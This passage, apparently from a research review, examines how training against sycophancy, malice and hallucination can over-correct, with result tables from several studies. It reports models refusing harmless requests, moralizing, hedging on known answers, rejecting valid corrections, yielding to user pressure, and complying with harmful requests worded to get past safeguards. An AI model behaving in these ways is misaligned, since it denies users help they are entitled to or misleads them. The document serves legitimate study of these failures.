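| | Balanced | 53.0 | 59.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 27.1 | 59.2 |
| | Resisting only | 54.7 | 19.4 |
| | Balanced | 61.7 | 60.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | None | 54.5 | 61.5 |
| | Resisting only | 50.7 | 13.7 |
| | Balanced | 80.4 | 68.7 |

In Mistral-7B, resistance training raised the resistance score by 39 points and lowered the score for accepting corrections by 43. That is roughly what would happen if the model had learned to change its answer less often without learning when to change it. Balanced training improved resistance in Mistral while lowering accepted corrections by about 6 points, and improved it in both Llama models without lowering accepted corrections.

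Refusals may explain part of the 70B model's drop from 61.5% to 13.7%, because a model that refuses to answer isn't counted as accepting a correction. On a separate test, in which a user asked "Are you sure?", some training runs had taught the model to refuse to answer questions at all. Training it only to resist also did not improve its resistance, and the results varied widely across three runs.

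There are also signs of contrariness. When the 70B model trained only to resist debated another model, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues observed that it "always disagrees" and sometimes refused to answer. They don't give a rate for either behavior or say what the model did when the other model agreed with it. In one printed example about the 1966 World Cup final, a model trained to resist defended its wrong answer by inventing an own goal. This could equally be stubbornness, since the model was defending an answer it had already given.

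On a benchmark that measures only how often models adopt misinformation, the untrained 70B model did so 60.8% of the time, the balanced model 22.7% and the resistance-trained model 15.1%. A developer using only that benchmark would have chosen the resistance-trained model, even though it rejected most valid corrections.

The researchers could predict with about 96% accuracy whether the balanced 8B model would switch answers, using only the probabilities it gave to its own answer and to the alternative. It tended to switch when the alternative seemed more likely, and the other speaker's apparent confidence made no significant difference. This rule is sensible for trivia, but it depends on what the model already knows, so a valid correction about something unfamiliar may look implausible.

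Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, also found that balanced preference training improved both resistance to misleading persuasion and openness to correction, while training on resistance alone did not improve both. Their results show why a high rate of accepted corrections is not a good target by itself. After three turns of persuasion on a test of professional knowledge, the original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had corrected 98.7% of its wrong answers but also abandoned 96.7% of its right ones. It accepted nearly every suggestion, so making it more discriminating would be expected to lower its acceptance rate somewhat.

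### Pressure and evidence

The persuasion experiments mix good arguments with mere insistence. Ma and colleagues separately measure how often a model abandons an initially correct answer under pressure alone and how often it changes an initially wrong answer when given evidence.

To apply pressure, the user suggests a wrong answer and asks whether the model is sure. As evidence, the researchers present a short passage supporting the right answer, either as a reference note or as the user's own claim.

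They then made preference pairs from each model's own replies. Anti-pressure pairs favor keeping a right answer when a user objects, while updating pairs favor changing a wrong answer when given evidence. They trained on each kind separately and on both together. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as percentage-point changes from the original model.

| Dataset | Training | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, user's claim |
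|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | Anti-pressure | −26.6 | +0.1 | −3.0 |
| | Both | −20.8 | +11.9 | +11.9 |
| PopQA (obscure people and things) | Anti-pressure | −41.9 | +9.6 | +11.3 |
| | Both | −46.9 | +13.5 | +20.1 |
| EX-FEVER (true-or-false claims) | Anti-pressure | −32.9 | −53.7 | −48.9 |
| | Both | −26.4 | +0.9 | +9.7 |
| AQuA (algebra problems) | Anti-pressure | −25.9 | −18.3 | −53.2 |
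| | Both | +11.1 | +7.3 | −0.2 |

Over-correction was most severe on EX-FEVER, where yielding to pressure fell by 32.9 points but updating on evidence fell by about 50, however the researchers presented the evidence. On PopQA, the same kind of training improved both behaviors. The question format may be one reason for the difference, though Ma and colleagues didn't test this. A true-or-false question has only one alternative answer, so yielding and updating both mean switching to it, and a model that learns not to switch will do neither. PopQA questions are open-ended, and the evidence often states the answer outright, which may make it easier to distinguish from a bare objection. Anti-pressure training also lowered ordinary accuracy on EX-FEVER by 7.1 points, so its harm wasn't limited to making the model resist changes.

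Across four models and four datasets, anti-pressure training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 cases, but updating got worse on at least one measure in 9 of those 12. That count includes small changes, such as the 3-point drop on TruthfulQA, which represents only about two questions. The other four cases were all in Qwen3-8B, which yielded only 17.1% of the time before training and yielded more on every dataset afterward. Fine-tuning directly on the preferred replies had similar results. It reduced yielding in 13 cases, and updating got worse in 9 of them.

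Training on both kinds of pairs helped, but it left a trade-off in 7 of 16 cases, and on algebra it made Llama-3.1 yield more often than before. Balancing the data encourages a model to distinguish pressure from evidence, but doesn't guarantee that it will learn to.

Presenting the same passage as a user's claim and as a reference note also gives some evidence about contrariness, since a contrarian model should resist the user's version more. On algebra, updating fell by 53.2 points for the user's claim and 18.3 for the note. Gemma-3-4B showed a smaller gap on PopQA, with drops of 15.7 and 3.4 points. On EX-FEVER, however, updating fell slightly less for the user's claim than for the note. These models may have learned to distrust users in some settings, but distrust is not contrariness, because ignoring what a user says is different from taking it as a reason to believe the reverse.

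### Why resistance and updating move together

Ma and colleagues estimated how much each neuron and attention head moved a model between the right and wrong answers, both when it yielded to pressure and when it updated on evidence, then compared the highest-ranked parts for each behavior. On TruthfulQA, the two behaviors shared 32 to 45 of their top 50 neurons and 26 to 35 of their top 50 attention heads, depending on the model. Unrelated sets of neurons would almost never overlap. The average cosine between the directions for yielding and updating ranged from 0.40 to 0.84 across models and datasets.

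These figures probably overstate how much the two behaviors have in common. In both cases, the researchers compared a conversation that had a follow-up message with one that had none, so any part of the model that responds to follow-up messages regardless of their content could appear in both sets. Using a conversation with an irrelevant follow-up as the baseline would help isolate the model's responses to pressure and to evidence.

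Shapira and colleagues ran a stronger test by disabling weights. They collected 512 examples in which a model had given in to a user, then estimated how much setting each weight w to zero would raise the loss on those sycophantic replies:

predicted change in loss = −w × (rate of change of the loss with respect to w)

A weight with a large positive score helps produce sycophantic replies. The researchers protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions, then set 1,000 of the highest-scoring remaining weights to zero, about one in ten million of the weights they could have chosen. None of the examples used to choose the weights contained a claim from an outside source.

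This pruning reduced the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave in to users on new questions from 57.4% to 37.5%. When the user objected after the model had answered, the rate fell from 84.7% to 48.6%. Removing random weights of similar size made no difference. But the pruned models also responded less to textbooks, experts and other sources that the prompt described as reliable. The table shows, in log-odds, how far a claim moved each model toward the claimed answer. Zero means no movement, and a negative number would mean movement away from that answer.

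| Model | Claim | From a user: before → after pruning | From a reliable source: before → after pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Right | 5.91 → 2.95 | 6.14 → 2.86 |
| | Wrong | 5.59 → 3.63 | 6.49 → 3.88 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Right | 19.06 → 13.29 | 24.86 → 18.72 |
| | Wrong | 16.37 → 9.42 | 24.97 → 15.91 |

Pruning Llama removed 53% of the effect of correct claims from reliable sources but only 40% of the effect of wrong ones, so the model lost more of the useful influence than the harmful. Pruning worked better on Qwen, where it removed 25% of the effect of correct claims and 36% of the effect of wrong ones. The remaining effects were all positive, so on average both models still moved toward what they were told, but less than before.

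General damage doesn't explain the change. Llama's MMLU score was 57.0% before pruning and 57.7% after, and the pruned model could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt. Qwen's MMLU score did fall by 3.6 points.

Shapira and colleagues also repeated the selection using only claims from reliable sources. The selected weights overlapped with the original set by 39% in Llama and 30% in Qwen. Repeating the original selection with different sycophantic examples gave overlaps of 85% and 70%, while selecting weights for plain factual recall gave about 1%. Sycophancy and useful updating therefore share only some of their weights, which fits the finding that balanced training can sometimes improve both.

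The overlap suggests that preventative steering carries a risk nobody has tested directly. A model that ends up below its baseline for yielding could also resist corrections, even though its training data contained no examples of resisting them. But this shift may not affect the model's behavior, since internal position and behavior also differed in the malice experiments.

### Recent and released models

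The same pattern appears in much larger models. Shapira and colleagues asked Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 multiple-choice questions, then measured how often each model adopted an answer suggested by the user or by a source described as trustworthy. Half the questions were ones the model had initially answered wrong, and for these the suggestion was correct.

| Model | Adopted the user's answer | Adopted a trustworthy source's answer |
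|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 21% | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 78% | 98% |

On a test of sycophancy alone, Opus 5 would look far better than Sonnet 5, but it also accepted corrections from an expert or a textbook much less often. These rates don't show that anti-sycophancy training caused the difference, because the models differ in many other ways. Opus 5 may be more confident in its answers, which would make it less likely to change them in response to any contradicting claim.

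To control for such differences, the researchers kept the model the same and varied its instructions. One system prompt asked it to avoid being overly agreeable and to check a user's claims before accepting them. Another told it not to change its answer just because the user objected. Neither prompt mentioned outside sources, but both made the models less likely to adopt answers from those sources as well as from users. Across the frontier models, the drop for sources correlated with the drop for users at 0.87. The correlation was 0.90 in two smaller open models, where the researchers also tested inference-time steering.

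A simple instruction can also lower a model's accuracy on questions where the user has made no claim. The prompt about being overly agreeable reduced how often Llama-3.1-8B gave in to users from 57.4% to 21.8%, a larger improvement than pruning achieved, but it also lowered the model's MMLU score from 57.0% to 35.9%.

Shapira and colleagues required the models to return only the letter of their chosen option. This may affect the size of the trade-off, since *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the trade-off depends on how much a model is allowed to write before answering.

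Developers rarely say publicly that reducing sycophancy made a released model worse in some other way. Anthropic did so in a post about protecting users' wellbeing. It trained Claude Haiku 4.5 with an emphasis on pushback, which its testing found "can sometimes feel excessive to the user". Anthropic reduced this tendency in Claude Opus 4.5.

Anthropic gave its models older conversations in which Claude may have been sycophantic and asked them to continue from the middle. Haiku 4.5 changed course appropriately in 37% of cases, compared with 16.5% for Sonnet 4.5 and 10% for Opus 4.5. Anthropic attributes Haiku's higher score to its training in pushback, and thinks reducing pushback in Opus probably explains its lower score. Opus 4.5 still did very well in simulated conversations that tested for sycophancy from the start, so a model can push back less without becoming broadly sycophantic.

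Anthropic's account links a training choice to a change that people noticed, which most laboratory experiments can't do. But excessive pushback could mean disputing correct statements, raising too many objections to reasonable plans, or making correct points in an irritating way. Anthropic doesn't report how often any of these happened or whether Haiku 4.5 rejected valid corrections.

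## Does steering against malice make a model over-refuse or moralize?

No published experiment appears to have tested whether a model preventatively steered against malice refuses harmless requests or lectures its users. Related experiments show that this steering can stop a model from learning a harmless habit. They also show that trait vectors can make a model refuse more often or less often, but not which effect a malice vector would have.

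### Looking beyond the malice score

Malice is the hardest of the three traits to assess because ordinary models already score about 0 on it, as Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did in Grant and colleagues' tests. Any further shift would have to show up in other behavior. The following made-up examples show which behaviors to check.

| Possible over-correction | Harmless request | Over-corrected reply |
|---|---|---|
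| Over-refusal | How to kill weeds in a driveway | Declines because the request involves killing |
| Moralizing | A firm letter asking a landlord to fix the heating | Adds a lecture on the landlord's feelings |
| Excessive niceness | Whether an email about a lottery prize is a scam | Urges the user to trust the sender |
| Lost assertiveness | Practice for a salary negotiation, with the model playing a tough boss | Grants the raise at once |

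All four replies would score 0 for malice. A model could also show one of these problems without the others, so each needs its own test.

Steering against the malice vector doesn't obviously push a model toward over-refusing or moralizing. The vector contrasts "evil" answers with those of an ordinary helpful assistant, so moving against it makes the model less like the "evil" assistant, but not necessarily more saintly. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) built separate vectors for "evil" and "nurturing" and found that they had roughly opposite effects on hostility and emotional attunement. But they compared the two vectors at inference time, which doesn't show that training a model away from malice makes it more nurturing.

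Grant and colleagues print one answer with a malice score of 0 from a steered model. Asked about conflicts between groups, the model recommended recognizing power dynamics and using them strategically, without refusing or moralizing. However, this model was trained with a steering coefficient of 2 and still gave malicious answers to other questions, so it was unlikely to show over-correction.

A model can also move away from malice internally without any steering. In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of Qwen2.5-32B on code with hidden security holes. The model's activations moved slightly away from a direction associated with misaligned answers, and only 0.3% of its answers were misaligned. That rate is so low that a further drop would be hard to detect.

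Drake and Eberstadt also tried the reverse of preventative steering. When they pushed a model away from the misalignment direction while training it on bad medical advice, the share of misaligned answers rose from about 24% to 50%. Random vectors caused no such rise. The compensation account predicts this result. "Steering against malice" during training can therefore increase it if developers choose the wrong sign.

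### Does less malice mean more flattery?

Grant and colleagues' results are evidence that malice and flattery are not opposite ends of one scale. If they were, pushing a model away from malice would make it flatter more. The researchers added each trait's vector while fine-tuning on data for the same trait and, separately, on data for the other trait. A dash marks a combination outside this comparison.

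| Vector added during training | Malice after malicious data | Sycophancy after sycophantic data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7 | 94.1 |
| Malice, coefficient 1.5 | 44.5 | 80.6 |
| Malice, coefficient 5 | — | 59.2 |
| Sycophancy, coefficient 1.5 | 87.1 | 56.2 |
| Sycophancy, coefficient 5 | 81.4 | — |

The malice vector lowered the final sycophancy score by 35 points. If malice and sycophancy were opposite ends of a single scale, the score would have risen. The vector would have pushed the model away from the sycophantic responses it was learning to imitate, and the weights would have had to learn even more sycophancy to compensate.

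Over-correcting for malice may therefore be more likely to reduce flattery than to increase it. The evidence is indirect because these models were trained on sycophantic data. A direct test would measure sycophancy in a model trained on malicious data with the malice vector. Less flattery also wouldn't rule out excessive niceness, since a model can be gentle with users without agreeing with them.

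The malice vector protected against sycophancy, but the sycophancy vector barely protected against malice. Overlap between the vectors can't explain the difference, because they had similar lengths and the angle between them is the same whichever one a developer adds. The gradients before training did predict it. With the malice vector added at a coefficient of 5, the data pushed the model away from both traits, while with the sycophancy vector, the data still pushed it toward malice at the steered layer. One possible reason is that the malice vector captures something broader, such as a departure from the model's usual honest advice, which sycophantic answers share.

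The sycophancy vector hardly protects against malice, but some inoculation prompts that ask for sycophancy seem to. Across all the sycophancy prompts, an average of 66% of the malice remained, and the final malice score ranged from 12.1 to 84.0 depending on the prompt.

### Losing a harmless habit

Grant and colleagues also tested whether steering against malice stops a model from learning other things from the same data. They converted every response in the malicious dataset to capital letters, so the data taught both malice and a harmless style. In the table, the malice scores come from the usual test questions, and the capitalization results come from separate questions they used to choose their settings.

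| Steering coefficient | Malice score | Letters in capitals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.2 | 99.4% |
| 1 | 61.1 | 97.2% |
| 1.5 | 45.7 | 79.4% |
| 2 | 32.5 | 50.8% |
| 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| 6 | 4.3 | 3.2% |

With weak steering, at a coefficient of 1, malice fell by about a third and the model still learned to write almost entirely in capitals. Stronger steering also suppressed the capitals. Their share fell to about half at a coefficient of 2 and to nearly zero at 3, although some malice remained even then.

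Steering had the side effect of keeping the model from learning to write in capitals, but it didn't create an opposite trait. The original model doesn't write in capitals either, so a steered model that writes normally hasn't acquired a new habit. At a coefficient of 6, the share of capitals was about what ordinary English contains. A model with the opposite trait would do something like avoid capitals even at the start of a sentence.

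The test is also severe because all the malicious responses were in capitals and no other responses were, so the model had no harmless examples from which to learn the style alone. Three other models wrote at least 93% of their letters in capitals after steering, but their malice scores were still between 42.0 and 67.6. A developer whose flawed data also teaches something useful, such as a house style, may have to give up some of that benefit to remove most of the malice.

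To test how steering affects learning from harmless data, Kaczér and colleagues added an "evil" vector at a coefficient of 5 while training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The model got 48.8% of the answers exactly right, compared with 41.6% without the vector. Steering did little harm to performance on algebra problems that gave the usual symbols new meanings.

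Steering interfered much more with reinforcement learning. Without the vector, rewarding the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for solving math problems raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. With the vector at a coefficient of 1, accuracy stayed almost unchanged at 66.0%, and at 5 it fell to 38.3%. This may be because a model in reinforcement learning learns from its own answers, and what it learns from answers written with the vector in place may not carry over once the vector is removed. These results show that steering against malice can interfere with learning, but they don't show whether the model became more likely to refuse.

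### How a trait vector can change refusal

A refusal direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Pushing a model along it usually makes the model refuse more. Steering along one direction also moves a model along any other direction that overlaps with it. Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length one, and let ⟨v, r⟩ be its overlap with a trait vector v. If the overlap is positive, adding v increases refusal and subtracting v reduces it. If the overlap is negative, the effects reverse. Preventative steering should act like subtracting v, so it should increase refusal when the overlap is negative.

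Steering against malice could plausibly make a model refuse more or less. A malicious assistant readily helps with harmful plans, so the malice vector might point away from refusal, and steering against it would then make the model refuse more. But malicious answers are also full of harmful content, and the refusal direction comes partly from the difference between harmful and harmless text. The two could therefore point the same way, in which case steering against malice would make the model refuse less.

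Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, measured the overlap for a range of behaviors in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They used inference-time steering and harmful requests worded to get past the models' safeguards. The overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in how much each vector changed compliance in five of the models, but almost none in the smallest.

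Overlap with the refusal direction also affected how models responded to harmless requests. In Qwen models, a vector for opposition to LGBTQ rights overlapped positively with that direction, and adding it sharply increased refusals of harmless requests. A vector for a model's awareness of being a text model overlapped negatively, and adding it reduced those refusals. A vector's meaning is therefore a poor guide to its effect on refusal, since steering toward a hostile opinion made these models refuse more.

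Li and colleagues then removed the overlap by replacing v with

v − ⟨v, r⟩r

Removing the overlap reduced the change in compliance by only 11% to 25% on average, depending on the model. The overlap predicts the side effect well but directly accounts for only part of it. The researchers suggest that refusal involves several directions and that later layers may recreate the removed overlap.

Steering can also change refusals sharply when the vector overlaps little with the refusal direction. Zhong and Li's vector for a compliant persona had a cosine of only −0.18 with the refusal direction in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, yet adding it reduced refusals of harmful requests from 97.4% to 1.6%. More than half of the new replies were degenerate text, so the model hadn't simply become obedient. Deleting the persona direction two layers later restored refusals to 85.9%, while deleting a random direction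 left them at 1.6%. Zhong and Li conclude that a persona can stop a model from expressing a refusal it has already computed. A low cosine before training therefore wouldn't rule out a change in refusal.

*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) reports that steering a model toward higher arousal (more intense emotion) reduced refusal and increased sycophancy. If a malice vector also raises arousal, steering against it could make a model refuse more and be less sycophantic. That would fit the drop in sycophancy in Grant and colleagues' experiment, but it is only a hypothesis.

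### What a push toward refusal does to harmless requests

Steering a model to refuse harmful requests usually makes it refuse more harmless ones too. In *OPIUM* (2026), a standard refusal vector lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's compliance with harmful requests from 32.5% to 14.1%, but it also lowered full compliance with harmless requests from 56.3% to 38.4%. A more selective method raised full compliance with harmless requests to 61.3%, but compliance with harmful requests went back up to 27.5%. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off for several refusal directions. Stronger steering increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

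Steering a model's internal features can produce something close to moralizing. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) raised features associated with harmful requests in Gemma-2-9B-IT, and the model refused 8 of 50 harmless questions. It declined to explain how to learn Spanish, calling this "a complex and potentially dangerous endeavor". When a different group of features was raised, the model refused by saying it was only a language model. A model can therefore over-refuse without moralizing, and counting refusals would miss this difference in tone.

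Steering that reduces over-refusal can also weaken a model's safety in ways that tests of its general abilities and closely related behavior miss. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé recommend both of those tests and a third, which checks whether the related behavior holds up under unusual wording. One method they tested on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model removed the overlap between unnecessary and justified refusal. Compliance with harmless requests that looked harmful rose from 43% to 100%, and the model's safety score on plainly worded harmful requests fell only from 97% to 94%. But on harmful requests worded to get past its safeguards, the score fell from 55% to 30%.

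### The missing test

All the refusal results so far come from inference-time steering. Preventative steering can also change refusal, but the available measurements cover only harmful requests and only traits other than malice. Tang and colleagues found that steering against sycophancy had mixed effects, whereas steering against hallucination made models refuse many more harmful requests. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, steering against sycophancy left compliance at 48% on one set of harmful requests but raised it from 42% to 59% on another. The second set came from XSTest, a test for exaggerated caution, but Tang and colleagues used only its unsafe prompts.

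Wang and colleagues likewise found that reduced sycophancy didn't reliably come with more refusals. In their largest model, the steering that sharply reduced sycophancy raised refusals of harmful requests by only 2.1% in relative terms, compared with ordinary fine-tuning. When users pressed for compliance, one version of their smallest model refused more often than the original had. That increase is welcome on harmful requests, but it would be a problem if the same model also refused harmless ones more often.

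The experiments closest to steering against malice measured trait scores, coherence and learning. Kaczér and colleagues judged defenses by whether they prevented broad misalignment, preserved learning and kept the text coherent, so they could have missed polite but needless refusals. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) provides a more suitable benchmark, which compares eight kinds of misaligned behavior with matched harmless controls and also tracks refusals. The paper applies it to eight models and 13 fine-tuning datasets. Running the benchmark on models trained with and without a malice vector would help show whether the steering causes over-refusal, but measuring moralizing would still require a separate rating of tone.

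## Does steering against hallucination make a model over-hedge or over-refuse?

Preventative steering against hallucination made three models refuse many more harmful requests, but nobody has measured whether it makes models withhold answers they know. Other ways of teaching a model to admit ignorance often have that effect. In one experiment, the trained model expressed doubt on roughly 70% of the general-knowledge questions it had answered correctly before training.

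### Why silence scores well

A model that misjudges what it knows can make up an answer or be too cautious about one it knows. Steering against hallucination aims to reduce the first error but may increase the second. For example, a model that knows the capital of Australia might hedge ("Canberra, but please check") or decline to answer ("I'm not sure"). Both replies are needlessly cautious, but the hedged one still gives the user the answer.

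A hallucination rate measures only how often a model invents answers, so declining a question improves it as much as answering correctly.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 10 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 70 |

Both have a hallucination rate of 10%, but A gives 70 correct answers and B gives 20. To separate such cases, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, use two measures:

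coverage = questions answered / all questions

risk = wrong answers / questions answered

The hallucination rate is coverage multiplied by risk. Model A has a coverage of 80% and a risk of 12.5%, while B has a coverage of 30% and a risk of 33%. Both therefore have a hallucination rate of about 10%, even though B answers fewer questions and gets a larger share of them wrong.

Zhang and colleagues point out that withholding answers at random also lowers the hallucination rate. If a model answers 100 questions and gets 40 wrong, withholding a random half of its answers would leave about 20 wrong. The hallucination rate would halve, but the risk (the share of given answers that are wrong) would still be about 40%.

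Models' refusals can be useful or excessive. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8% of the test subjects correctly, but Llama hallucinated on 30.0% and Gemma on 58.7%. Llama declined more of the questions it would otherwise have got wrong, apparently without giving fewer correct answers. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) cites a case of excessive refusal from the HalluLens benchmark. On one task, Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct had the lowest hallucination rate on the questions it attempted, but it refused 56.77% of the answerable questions.

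Even coverage and risk don't show whether a model knew the answers it withheld. For that, researchers need to compare it with the original model. An and Xu (2025), in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*, call a question "known" if the original model answered it correctly. The most direct measure of over-correction is then

over-abstention rate = known questions the new model declines / all known questions

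The trait score in the steering experiments can't supply this figure, since a needless "I don't know" doesn't raise it.

### What happened to the missing facts?

Chen and Arditi's experiment on teaching a model new facts is the closest anyone has come to testing preventative steering for lost knowledge. They expected such training to increase hallucination. A true fact from after a model's original training looks much like an invented one to the model, so training it to state new facts could also train it to make claims it has low confidence in.

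They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write 1,000 facts about events after December 2023, then turned each one into 20 short question-and-answer conversations. After fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on these conversations, they asked it reworded questions about each fact, and GPT-4.1-mini judged whether its answers were right. For each kind of steering, the table gives accuracy at the coefficient that returned the hallucination score to its original level of about 20.

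| Condition | Accuracy on new facts |
|---|---|
| Original model | about 6% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 93% |
| Preventative steering, coefficient 1.25 | 79% |
| Inference-time steering, coefficient 2.0 | 37% |

The original model's 6% comes from facts it could guess from earlier events. Preventative steering lowered accuracy by 14 percentage points, and inference-time steering lowered it by 56.

Chen and Arditi don't report whether the missing answers were refusals, hedges or errors. A refusal would be evidence of over-correction, but a wrong date might only mean that the model learned the fact badly.

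A model can also deny that the thing in question exists. Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026), in *DeclineCraft*, asked models about items added to Minecraft after the models' training. Qwen3 32B wrote that copper horse armor was not a recognized item and would give no protection, but the armor exists and gives four points of protection. When models could reason before answering, 8 of 13 admitted ignorance less often, by 14 percentage points on average, and mostly denied that the item existed instead. A steered model that denied a real event would be wrong, but it might not appear to be inventing anything.

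The two kinds of steering probably lost answers for different reasons. With inference-time steering, the model had already learned the facts, and turning off the vector would restore the 93%. The vector must have kept the model from stating many of those facts, by making it cautious or by disrupting its answers. Disruption probably caused at least some of the loss, because the same steering also substantially lowered MMLU scores, which hedging would hardly affect.

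Preventative steering left MMLU almost unchanged, so general damage is a less likely explanation for its 14-point loss. The model may have become reluctant to state the new facts. It may also have learned some of them in a way that depended on the vector, making them harder to recall once the researchers removed it. The hallucination score returned to its original level without falling below it, but this doesn't show which explanation is right because the score doesn't measure caution about facts the model has just learned.

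### More refusals of harmful requests

Tang and colleagues tested whether preventative steering affects safety and found a large side effect. They gave the models harmful requests from HarmBench, and a classifier judged whether each model complied. The table shows the percentage of requests the models complied with after fine-tuning without steering and after fine-tuning with the vector at a coefficient of 3.

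| Model | Steering against hallucination | Steering against sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.0 → 22.0 | 8.2 → 11.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 72.3 → 4.4 | 20 → 14 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 91.2 → 6.3 | 48 → 48 |

Steering against hallucination changed refusals far more than it changed hallucination, which stayed at 70% or above in all three models. Most of the change in refusals came at coefficients up to 1.25, where hallucination scores were still above 96%. But the effect didn't always grow with the coefficient. In Llama, compliance reached a low of 14.5% at a coefficient of 2.25 and then rose.

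Steering against sycophancy had much smaller effects, which depended on the test. Llama complied with more HarmBench requests, but its compliance with the unsafe requests in XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. Qwen2.5-7B complied with fewer HarmBench requests and more of the unsafe XSTest requests. Its score for harmful compliance on StrongREJECT, a third set of harmful requests, fell from 17% to 5%, and the 14B model's fell from 67% to 61%.

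The hallucination results look like a strong shift toward caution, but they don't establish over-refusal because all the requests were harmful, including those from XSTest. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

The results also don't show that the models refuse more than they did originally. Fine-tuning on hallucinated answers seems to have made the models refuse less, perhaps because it taught them to answer everything. Steering may only have prevented that decrease. We would need the original models' refusal rates to find out, but Tang and colleagues measured those models' trait scores and coherence, not their responses to harmful requests.

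The closest substitutes for the original models' compliance rates come from the unsteered models trained on sycophantic data, which complied with 8%, 20% and 48% of HarmBench requests. After steering against hallucination, both Qwen models complied with far fewer requests than their sycophancy-trained counterparts, so they may refuse more than they originally did. Llama complied with more than its counterpart. This comparison is only weak evidence, because training on sycophantic data may also have made the models refuse less.

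A hallucination vector might affect refusal, since "I don't know" and "I can't help with that" are both ways of not answering. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, looked for a connection in Qwen3-4B by comparing a direction for lacking knowledge with a refusal direction. To find the direction for lacking knowledge, they wrote pairs of questions that differed in one phrase, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote a novel that doesn't exist, and took the average difference in activations.

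The most effective versions of the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.19, and steering along either one affected both kinds of abstention. In one example, the unsteered model said it didn't recall a nonexistent film character. When the researchers subtracted the refusal direction, the model named an actress who had supposedly played her. Adding the directions at some layers also made the model decline more questions it should have answered.

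These results come from inference-time steering in small models, and the directions aren't persona vectors. The results make a side effect on refusal plausible, but don't fully explain what Tang and colleagues found. If the vector worked mainly through a shared tendency not to answer, the models should also have become more cautious about facts, yet they kept inventing them. The training data may explain this difference. The models were still being trained to invent facts, but the data probably contained few harmful requests, so little would have opposed a shift toward refusing those.

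The high hallucination scores also count against broad over-hedging in these models, although they could be too cautious on other subjects.

### Training models to admit ignorance

Experiments on abstention training measure more directly how a model's responses change on questions it can answer. Researchers usually find out which training questions the model gets right, then train it to answer those and express doubt about the rest. This training doesn't use a steering vector, so the results are indirect evidence about steering. They show how easily a model that learns to express doubt about questions it can't answer starts doing the same on questions it can.

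An and Xu trained models on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank questions about facts, then tested them on Pararel and on other subjects. They compared several methods, including R-Tuning and SE-Tuning. R-Tuning sorts the training questions by whether the model answered them correctly. SE-Tuning sorts them by how much the model's answers vary in meaning across repeated attempts. The table shows the percentage of questions that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered correctly.

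| Training | Pararel | TriviaQA (general knowledge) | SciQ (science exams) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1 | 51.7 | 68.8 |
| R-Tuning | 31.8 | 15.1 | 19.9 |
| SE-Tuning | 28.0 | 10.7 | 34.5 |
| FISCORE | 51.9 | 51.3 | 58.0 |

R-Tuning caused over-refusal, especially on questions unlike those used for training. An and Xu don't report the over-abstention rate, but their other scores imply that the R-Tuned model withheld roughly 30% of known answers on Pararel, the kind of question it was trained on, and 70% on TriviaQA.

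An and Xu counted any answer marked "unsure" as an abstention, so "withheld" is a little strong. A user might still see the right answer next to the warning, which is closer to over-hedging than to refusal. But the warning isn't useful if it appears on most of the answers the model knows.

The paper's own method, FISCORE, avoided nearly all of the loss on TriviaQA but still lost about 11 points on SciQ. During training, the model answers each question ten times, and a second model groups answers that mean the same thing. The trained model earns one reward for being right and another for being "sure" of an answer from a group of at least five or "unsure" of an answer from a smaller group. The method therefore teaches confidence as well as doubt, much as balanced training does for persuasion.

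*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) provides a real counterpart to models A and B. Its version of R-Tuning replaced the answer with "I don't know" for every question the model had failed in all 256 attempts. The alternative, also called TruthRL, uses reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer. The table gives average percentages over four sets of questions, with the models given no access to documents. The last two columns are calculated from the first two.

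| Model | Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 22.7 | 61.4 | 15.9 | 73 |
| | R-Tuning | 9.8 | 11.3 | 78.9 | 54 |
| | TruthRL | 18.6 | 12.9 | 68.5 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 | 62 |
| | R-Tuning | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 | 63 |
| | TruthRL | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 | 40 |

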